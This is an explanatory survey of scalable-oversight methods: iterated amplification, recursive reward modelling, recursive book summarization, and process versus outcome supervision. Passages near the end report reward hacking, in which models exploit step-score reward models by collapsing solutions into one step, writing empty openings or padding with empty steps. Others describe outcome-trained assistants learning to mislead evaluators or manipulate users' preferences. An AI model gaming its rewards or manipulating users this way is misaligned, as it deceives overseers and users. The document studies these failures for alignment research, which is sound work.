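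Training can leave gaps in a model's abilities even when every label is correct. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop much like iterated amplification, in which a model labels hard problems by combining its answers to easier ones. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated digit. For a long string, the system took the longer of the runs found in its two halves. This gives the wrong answer when the longest run crosses the join. For example, 01111 and 11200 contain runs of four and two 1s, but joined together they contain a run of six. The researchers could filter out such cases, but then no training example had a run longer than those in its halves. The model's accuracy was high overall but fell almost to zero on runs that crossed the join and were at least three digits longer than any run in either half. A team that checked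 only average accuracy would miss this failure.

### How errors compound

Suppose X answers the simplest questions correctly 99% of the time, every harder question needs two correct answers from the level below, and X learns its labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, accuracy after d levels is

$$p_d = 0.99^{2^d}$$

| Levels above the simplest questions | Share of correct labels |
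|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 28% |

Errors accumulate as they do in a tree of human workers, but here the model learns the mistakes and nobody can go back to correct the faulty step. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on accuracy on the simplest questions. If that accuracy were 99.9%, the labels would still be 94% correct after six levels.

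Independence is a convenient assumption and may well be wrong. Shin and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't need it. A combined label can be wrong only if one of the subanswers is wrong or the rule for combining them is faulty, so

$$\text{label error} \le \text{chance of a wrong subanswer} + \text{error of the rule}$$

With a sound rule and two subanswers, the error rate can at most double at each level. If it starts at 1%, at most 64% of the labels are wrong after six levels. If the two subanswers are always wrong together, the error rate stays at 1%.

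The 2018 experiments show the start of this pattern. Christiano and colleagues found that H′ and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X alone at the level below. The losses stayed small enough for X to learn all five puzzles. Some of the puzzles had only a few levels, and all of them had easily checked facts at the bottom.

Correction doesn't have to be perfect to stop the growth. Suppose H checks each combined answer and manages to put right a share c of the wrong ones. While errors are rare, the error rate changes at each level by a factor of about

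$$2(1-c)$$

If H corrects half of the errors, the factor is 1 and accuracy stays near 99% at every level. If H corrects 80%, the factor is 0.4 and harder questions get more reliable labels than easy ones. With ten subanswers instead of two, H would have to correct 90% to keep the factor at 1, which is a reason to prefer splitting questions into few parts.

The hand-written programs did some checking. In the shortest-path puzzle, H looked up whether the first step X proposed was possible and compared it with an alternative. When replies contradicted one another, H returned a question mark instead of an answer. A person could make similar checks, such as asking for the same fact in two ways, but is less likely to notice a wrong reply that fits with the others.

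### When a model learns from its own mistakes

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely how errors build up over many rounds. The researchers trained small models on easy problems with correct answers, then had them answer slightly harder ones and train on their own answers. This method has the same weakness as iterated amplification, because each round's labels come from the previous round's model, but it differs in that it does not split the problems.

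Models learned some tasks well without any correction. A model that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, went on to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. With numbers written in the usual order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The researchers call this an error avalanche, in which wrong labels make the next model worse, and that model then produces even worse labels.

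Two simple filters prevented it. Wrong answers were often too short, because the model had dropped digits or steps, so the researchers threw out any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication.

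A vote among models, like one among human judges, works only if the voters make different mistakes. It also requires five times as much training, and it discards the questions on which the models disagree, which may be the ones they most need to learn.

Lee and colleagues then added errors to the labels on purpose. The models tolerated up to a certain share of wrong labels without collapsing, and that share was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Random answers did less damage than errors that resembled the model's own, such as a missing digit near the end. This suggests that distillation can reduce the effect of scattered mistakes, so the table above may overstate the harm they do. Distillation does not help with mistakes that follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern.

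The models also became less accurate over later rounds on problems they had labelled wrongly. Lee and colleagues kept all the old labels in the training set, so the models kept training on their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues replaced each label after about ten uses, so that a better X could relabel the same kind of question.

### The loop with language models

In mid-2019, according to Evans and colleagues, the 2018 paper was still the only one to have implemented iterated amplification, and nobody had published research aimed at tasks in ordinary language. Shin and colleagues came much closer to such tasks. They used three versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5, with two, four and nine billion parameters. As in the 2018 paper, nobody split questions during training. The splits came with the questions, and no H′ was trained to learn them.

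Their first experiment with a language model used Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. The smallest model learned 119 single commands, such as one that outputs the first five lines of a text. It then had to write chains of commands from a description of each step. The system labelled a chain by prompting the model for each command separately and joining the results. The model trained on these labels to write the whole chain at once, starting with chains of two commands, then three, then four.

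After three rounds, the model wrote 88% of test chains correctly, averaged over lengths from two to six commands, so it could also handle chains longer than any it had trained on. A model that trained on its own attempts at whole chains made little progress. The researchers had kept 30 of the commands out of the training chains, though the model still practised them singly. That practice was not enough for the model to combine them reliably, as accuracy was 73% on chains with one of these commands and 46% on chains made entirely of them.

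The second experiment used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take two to four facts to answer. One example is "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first identifies the person as George III, then puts his name into the next question and gets 1820. It is then trained to answer the original question in one step from the same passages.

All three models improved, while training on direct answers again achieved little. Accuracy on four-fact questions rose even during the first two rounds, when the training questions needed only two or three facts. But many labels were wrong. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's labels were correct, compared with 65% of the largest model's, and the smallest model improved least. The filters checked that an answer had the right form and appeared in the text, so a wrong name could easily pass.

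In a more controlled experiment, the results depended heavily on the starting model. Small models learned to find a route through one room on a grid, and the system joined their routes to label chains of up to 13 rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on chains of two to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. If errors in separate rooms were independent, joining routes from the starting models would give averages of about 96% and 25%. Both models fell below these figures, the stronger one by more, so the stronger model's main problem was probably the difficulty of learning to find a long route in one step, rather than compounding errors in the labels.

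Imperfect labels can prepare a model for other training. Shin and colleagues gave a model chains of five operations on a string of letters and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It never produced one, so it had nothing to learn from. After a short period of training on combined labels, of which only 77% were correct, it succeeded often enough to learn from the rewards and improved steadily. On a set of Python programs that the model could sometimes write unaided, the same preparation gave 55.6% accuracy, while rewards alone gave 54.3% with twice the computation. In both cases a program could check the final answer, so training on rewards could correct mistakes the model had learned from the combined labels.

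## Combining decomposition with learning from human feedback

In the 2018 puzzles, the model learned by copying the answers that H and its assistants produced. RLHF instead rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Decomposition and amplification can be combined with RLHF because they help people make judgments worth learning from, and RLHF trains the model on those judgments. A team can therefore choose separately whether the person works alone or with help, and whether the model is trained to copy answers or to produce answers the person approves of.

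| | The model imitates answers | The model maximises a reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | Training on demonstrations | RLHF |
| Models help the person | Iterated amplification, as tested in 2018 | Recursive reward modelling |

### Copying an answer or winning a comparison

If the team chooses imitation, the new model learns to reproduce the answer that H and the copies of X give together, as in the 2018 puzzles. If the team chooses rewards, the new model writes two answers and H, with X's help, picks the better one. The rest is ordinary RLHF, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, except that the reward model predicts the choices of a person who has help.

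With imitation, H and X must be able to produce a good answer together, and the model is trained to match it. With rewards, they only have to recognise a good answer, so the model can find answers that neither would have written. Rewards therefore rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. This isn't the case for a bare yes-or-no question, because checking whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering, but it is the case if the model also has to explain its answer. The drawback of rewards is that the model will also find answers that the reward model overrates.

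### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes training a series of models from human feedback, with each model helping a person judge the next one's outputs. The person first trains A₁ with RLHF on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the outputs of A₂, which learns a harder task. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. The paper describes the method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

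Their main example is a model that learns to write fantasy novels. Judging one attempt means reading a whole novel, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The helpers are also trained with RLHF. In the 2018 puzzles, by contrast, X helped by answering smaller questions of the same kind.

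The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the writer can get a high score with a plot that doesn't. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes turn into larger ones in the model it helps to train. If a team could keep these errors within bounds, it could argue that the whole series is reliable much as in a proof by induction, where A₁ is sound and each sound model produces a sound successor.

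They also use logic to estimate how wide a range of problems the method could handle. Plain RLHF resembles the question "Is there an x that passes the check?", where the model proposes x and a person checks it. With one helper, the question becomes "Is there an x that passes the check against every objection y?" In chess, this is the difference between finding a checkmate in one move and finding a move that wins against every reply. Each further helper adds another layer, and mathematicians can express nearly all the statements they care about with a finite number of layers. But the analogy assumes that the models find the best x and y and that the person's final check is correct.

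*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) noted that nobody had yet applied such methods to large-scale systems, though simpler schemes inspired by them had been used. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still considers it too early to rank recursive reward modelling for deployed AI agents against debate or the labelling of intermediate steps.

### A book as a tree of summaries

One of the simpler schemes covers a task from the fantasy example, summarising a plot. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), including Christiano and Leike, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

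A fixed program cut each book into short passages, which the model summarised. The program then joined neighbouring summaries, the model summarised the combined text, and this continued until one summary remained. The height of a task is its distance above the original text, and its depth is its distance below the final summary. The table describes a typical book. The number of tasks at height 2 is an estimate from the other figures.

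| Height | What the model summarises | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from height 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts at the same depth as would fit. Giving it the earlier text instead worked worse because too little of it fit. The tasks at all heights are alike, and a single model trained on every height did better than separate models for heights 0 and 1.

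To collect a label, the team used its best models to build the tree up to the chosen task. A labeller then either wrote a summary for that task or compared summaries by the model in training. Labellers judged whether a summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense, and, mainly higher in the tree, whether it described broad developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so that longer ones would not be preferred just for including more. The team used the written summaries as demonstrations and the comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

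For a typical book, the person judging the final summary read three summaries, fewer than 1,000 words in total, and didn't check them against the book. If a lower-level summary named the wrong murderer, a final summary that repeated the mistake could still get the highest rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge against the original text, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid, but this would have complicated the task, and the models could not read enough text at once.

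Each task was also its own episode in reinforcement learning, so the model received a reward only for the summary it wrote in that task. If that summary left out a detail that later turned out to be essential, the poor final summary did not reduce the reward for the earlier one.

Wu and colleagues describe the project as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, and also as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries count as help for the judge. They skipped the distillation step, in which one model is trained to summarise a whole book directly. That would have required a model that could read a whole book, and it would have saved little computation because most of the computation was used at the lowest level.

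### Training from the bottom up

Labellers can't give much useful feedback on a summary of bad summaries, so the team started with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, it added the height-1 task that combines them, completing the "first subtree". It then moved on to tasks from the whole tree. The team had no fixed rule for when to start each stage and moved on when it thought the model was good enough.

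This order also limits a problem that the method creates. The model learns to combine summaries written by an earlier model, but in use it combines its own. If the earlier model always named the characters and the new one often writes "he" or "she", the new model may confuse the characters, because it wasn't trained on summaries like these. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It returns after every round of training, and it is worse higher in the tree and later in the book, where more of the input comes from models. H′ had a similar problem in the 2018 puzzles, because X's replies kept changing.

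The team did not measure the shift, but generally found that extra training at height 0 led to better-rated summaries at height 1. The team suggested building new trees during training, so that the model would work from its own summaries. Longer episodes covering more of a tree would do the same. However, the model would then see fewer trees for the same computation, and the reward model would have to score text less like the text people had compared.

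### The price of a label

Labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage at height 0, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, so each demonstration took 6.5 minutes. The team usually collected three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across them, and measured an average of 1.8 minutes per comparison.

To summarise a whole book directly, labellers needed over 12 hours to read it and another hour to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. In the labeller time needed for 100,000 labels, the team could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books.

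The factor of 50 compares single labels, and a label for one passage is worth less than a summary of a whole book. Even at 6.5 minutes each, the 224 tasks in a typical tree would have taken people 24 hours, almost twice as long as reading and summarising the book. The saving comes from models doing nearly all of the tasks, as in Ought's trees. The team did not train a model on direct labels for comparison and thought this would probably have been infeasible with the methods of the time.

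Someone who has read a book could also provide more than one label. The team found it difficult to get several distinct summaries from the same reader, but it is easier to have a reader judge several summaries written by different models, and the team did this for its final test.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For that test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

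On average, the models' summaries were much worse than the human ones. Over 5% of summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books, but the 5% in the detailed results is a share of summaries. The team generated three summaries per book from each model, so a user with only one would not know whether it was among the good ones.

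Training on the first subtree alone worked about as well as training on the whole tree, even though the first subtree covers only about 6% of a typical book. The model could apply what it learned from judgments about openings to the rest of the book. This is encouraging for tasks whose pieces are all alike, but disappointing because labels from higher in the tree should have taught the model to write a better overall summary.

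The last model trained on whole trees was even worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this and couldn't rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so labels from high in the tree may have been too noisy. Also, only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks used original passages, while nearly 90% of the tasks in a real tree do.

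The same labellers provided both demonstrations and comparisons, which allowed a direct comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. The team used a 6-billion-parameter model and only the opening passages. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitation with 20,000 demonstrations. At the times given above, labelling takes about 1,400 hours for the 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, and about 2,200 hours for the 20,000 demonstrations, so it makes sense to start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons once the model is reasonably good.

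Two automatic tests gave mixed results. On BookSum, which compares summaries with existing human ones, the best OpenAI model beat previous systems by three to four points on ROUGE, a measure of shared words and phrases. For single words, it scored 43.2 against 39.5. Some of BookSum's texts may have been in GPT-3's training data. NarrativeQA consists of questions about books and film scripts, which a separate model answered from the summaries. Its answers scored 21.6 on one version of ROUGE, compared with 32.0 for the best existing system, which was built for answering questions. GPT-3 did extremely well on NarrativeQA without any summary, so a high score there doesn't prove that a model used the text it was given.

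### Details too small for any one summary

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The labellers said the most frequent and serious problem was that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. It also often missed the point of the book, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model had trouble with flashbacks and gave more attention to the beginning of a book than to the rest.

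Some of these mistakes come from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, and by then it is missing from the summaries. Resentment may build up slowly through details that are each too small to include. Summarising each passage better would not solve this, because the importance of a detail depends on text outside the passage.

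A small experiment suggests a partial remedy. The researchers gave the model one of 100 questions about books and scripts at every step of the tree and asked for an answer or any relevant information. By their own count, 29 of the final texts answered the question correctly, compared with 10 when the model summarised without knowing the question. Workers on separate pieces evidently do better when they know the purpose of the whole task, which Ought's design largely prevented. But the researchers had to rerun the whole tree for each question, and a general summary has no specific question to include at each step.

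The model also filled gaps from memory. When the researchers changed many of the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, it still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort. A labeller who sees only the lower summaries could not easily tell that such a name came from outside the text. But the tree, unlike a single long answer, lets a person trace a specific claim to the passage it came from and find the step that introduced the error.

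### What long context windows changed

These results came from a 2021 model that could read about 1,500 words at once. Current models can read a whole novel. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens. Each model could read over 500,000 tokens. Merging summaries is still useful for models with smaller context windows, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses it as one of its standard methods.

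A model that sees the whole book can, in principle, connect a clue in chapter 2 with its explanation in chapter 30. Long context windows also remove the main obstacle to distillation, because a team could now train one model to go from book to summary. But Hicke and colleagues found that models' summaries still emphasize different parts of a book than people's do. They matched each sentence in the models' summaries, and in plot summaries from Wikipedia, to the chapters it describes. On average, sentences in the human summaries referred to a point 54% of the way through the book, compared with 57% for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose summaries concentrated markedly on the final chapters. Averaged over all the models, the bias towards the end was stronger when they had the full text than when they had only the title.

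The difference is small, and a summary can differ from Wikipedia's without being worse. No readers rated the quality of these summaries, and another model did the matching and made some errors. Full text did clearly help models cover more chapters. They skipped 27% with it, compared with 42% when they had only the title. GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the human writers did.

Famous books are a poor test of reading because models may remember them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The judges, again models, usually preferred the summaries written from the full text, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few other works they often preferred the ones written from memory.

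### The person still has to read the book

A longer context window doesn't help a person read faster. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for the reading by hiring people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. The 14 readers covered 26 books and judged five model summaries of each. GPT-4 had split the summaries into claims, and the readers marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.

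Even readers who knew the story took about 11 hours per book, or five and a half minutes per claim. They received $200 per book, or $40 per summary, for a total of $5,200. At these rates, 10,000 labelled summaries would cost $400,000 and take 22,000 hours, and the team would have to find people who had recently read the right books. Each summary would take about 2.2 hours to label, which is less than the 12 hours someone would need to read a book for every label, but far more than the 1.8 minutes a comparison took in the 2021 project.

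The readers rated about 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus as faithful, and about 78% of the claims by each of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 had worked from pieces of about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo from pieces of 100,000. GPT-4 Turbo's claims were no more faithful despite the larger pieces, though this isn't a clean test of piece size because the models differ. About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning about the story, not by looking up a contradicting sentence.

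Models might do the checking instead, but in 2024 they did it badly. The best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored only 58 out of 100 at identifying unfaithful claims, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. *LongNovel* (2026) tested newer models on summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Half the summaries contained errors, many inserted on purpose, so guessing would give 50%. On the longest texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 67%, GPT-5.2 74% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%. There were only 100 summaries of texts that long, so DeepSeek's figure could plausibly be between 75% and 90%, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a checker that is wrong about one summary in six can't replace a careful reader as the source of gold labels.

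Splitting the check into pieces did not reliably help. The researchers had models compare short segments of a summary with the most relevant parts of the book, then applied the same weakest-link rule as Ought. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 67% to 50% on the longest texts, while GPT-5.2 rose by one point. The researchers attribute the difference to DeepSeek-v3's lower initial accuracy, which made its mistakes accumulate faster over the separate verdicts.

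*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) found the opposite for rating a whole story, which depends less on any single sentence. Models that read an entire book in one pass gave ratings that matched human ratings poorly, and the study recommends combining ratings of the parts or judging from a summary. A team that wants a model's help judging long texts therefore has to test both approaches on its own task.

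Checking a summary's claims also misses whatever the summary leaves out. If the summary omits a presidency, so will the list of claims taken from it. The readers in *FABLES* often complained of missing events, details and themes, which they noted in separate comments on the whole summary. To notice an omission, the judge has to know the book or have a list, made independently of the summary, of what a good summary should contain.

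## Labelling steps and criteria instead of whole answers

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so a judge can mark each item separately instead of giving a single verdict on the whole answer. In process supervision, the judge labels each step of the model's solution, as well as or instead of the result. Both methods divide the judgment into parts, as factored evaluation does, but nobody has to build a tree of questions, because a written solution already comes in steps and an expert can write the criteria before any answer exists.

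### The case for judging the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained why Ought preferred process supervision to outcome labels, which judge only the final result. One reason is that outcomes are often unavailable. A chess game produces a result within the hour, but a team that trains a model to make long-range forecasts or policy decisions may wait decades for the results. People can still judge whether a forecast uses sound evidence and reasoning.

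The other reason to label steps is safety. A model trained on outcomes learns whatever earns a good evaluation, which may include misleading the evaluator. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, the model gets no extra reward when an action later changes their preferences, so it has no incentive to change them.

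Some readers of Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument doubted that a system built from many understandable parts is easier to predict than one trained for a known outcome. They thought people's limited time might be better spent describing the outcome well. Developers also have a strong incentive to tune all the parts for the final result, after which the parts may no longer do what their names suggest. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged this incentive. They also acknowledged that training for the end result had already outperformed hand-structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

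Process supervision also requires people who understand the process. A program can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area, but only a specialist can judge whether a step in its design was sensible. Labelling steps therefore helps an unqualified judge only if the steps are simpler than the whole.

### Debugging a chain of questions

Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (ICE) is a tool for writing programs that split a task into many calls to a language model. People, a model, or both can carry out the steps of the same program. ICE records the input and output of every call, so a developer can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. Ought (2022) released it with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, and used it to improve Elicit.

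*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which a developer starts with the simplest possible way to split a task into steps and tests it on papers for which an expert has already written the correct answers. The developer uses the records to find the step that fails most often, improves it by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewriting its instructions, and runs the test again.

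In Elicit's original method, one model picked the paragraph most relevant to a question, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph. Reppert and colleagues refined this method on two sets of questions about medical trials. They then tried the second of the resulting methods, unchanged, on QASPER, a set of questions about language processing papers.

| Question | Test items | Original method | Refined method |
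|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The first row is an example of how the records are useful. All 14 of the original errors were trials that did have a placebo, and in every case the first step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. The researchers added two new lines of reasoning. The first imitated how they themselves read a paper, by working out the groups in the trial and checking whether any received a placebo. The second asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. The records showed that almost all of the improvement came from the second.

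A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, but only 10% on describing the placebo. The 70% on sticking to the treatment also looks less impressive because papers gave this information for only 56 of the 135 groups. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right 59% of the time, more often than the original method.

Expert labels helped improve single steps. To train a model to find passages about patients dropping out, the researchers had several weak models suggest passages and experts correct the suggestions. They preferred methods that needed no more than a few hours of expert time, and this one raised accuracy on that step from 72% to 94%.

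In all these tests the researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell which changes helped. The study shows that visible steps make errors easier to find and fix. It doesn't test process supervision on questions whose outcome nobody can check, which is where Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it mattered most.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers can compare step and outcome labels directly in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and people can check the working. Uesato's team at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison, using GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and a model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers counted all earlier steps as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect, so one mark was enough to label every step. This gave 9,856 step labels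 on 1,560 solutions.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. For example, one problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

The table compares two 70-billion-parameter models, one trained only on whether its final answers were right and the other trained to imitate complete human solutions. Each generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

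| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

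Outcome labels were nearly as good for getting answers right and took much less work to produce, because an answer is a few characters long and a worked solution can run to hundreds of words. Step-by-step training improved the reasoning much more than it improved the answers. But the figures for reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes that both raters noticed, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes that either rater noticed.

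The reward model trained on outcomes also did unexpectedly well. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

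*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI published the results as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team trained one reward model on step labels and another on outcome labels, both based on GPT-4, and had each choose among 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcome labels and 69.6% for a majority vote.

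To compare whole solutions, the step-trained model multiplied its estimates that each step was correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This is a softer version of Ought's weakest-link rule, and it too puts long solutions at a disadvantage.

The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the labelled steps came mainly from solutions chosen to be informative. Because of these differences, the researchers ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of the human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results at every dataset size.

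"Let's Verify Step by Step" chose which solutions to label in a way that is useful to any team with a limited budget. It picked "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so a person's label was sure to correct something. In the small-scale tests, each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. But the method relies on an automatic check of the final answer, which a team labelling five-hour tasks doesn't have.

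The cost of step labels also depends on that check. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes them as far more expensive than outcome labels, because someone has to judge every step, not only the result. This is true if a program can check the result for free. If it can't, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a judge has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right. Recording where that mistake is adds little work and gives the label more information.

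### Why answer checks replaced many step labels

Neither mathematics study led to a general move towards human step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a Chinese reasoning model whose training used automatic checks instead for mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and the model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

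For each question the model wrote 16 answers. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the algorithm computed

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All the words in an answer share its value, including any wasted or mistaken steps on the way to a correct result. With enough questions, useful steps turn up more often in successful answers, and the model learns them without anyone having labelled a step.

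DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in large-scale training, the model learned to get high scores without reasoning better. Reward models also need retraining, which takes computation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an early attempt by DeepSeek to reward single steps, which it abandoned. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

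Other researchers have seen models exploit step scores during training. In the experiments in *Stop Summation* (2025), one reward calculation penalised solutions with many steps, and the model learned to write everything as a single step. In another case, the model wrote an empty opening and stopped. The reward model gave the opening a high score because it read from left to right, so the score could not reflect the fact that nothing followed. Adding a check of the final answer helped, but training still collapsed at training step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* notes a related problem, in which the model pads its solution with wordy but empty steps.

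DeepSeek still needed reward models for requests such as writing, where no program can check the answer. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer made the model more likely to exploit them.

### Step labels without step labellers

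*VeriGate* (2026) treats outcome checks and step scores as complementary, because an outcome check is reliable but doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong. Step scores provide information about individual steps but are easier to exploit. Posterior GRPO, one of the methods in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), combines the two for programming by rewarding good reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

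Most of the step scores now come from computation rather than people. A common method is to stop a solution after step t, have a model complete it N times, and count how many completions reach the known answer:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{\text{completions that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

If six of eight completions started just before a step succeed, but only one of eight started just after it does, the step probably contains a mistake. Scoring a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions. The score can be misleading because it measures how likely the model is to finish successfully from that point. A correct step towards a difficult proof may score badly, and a wrong step may score well if the model usually notices and repairs it.

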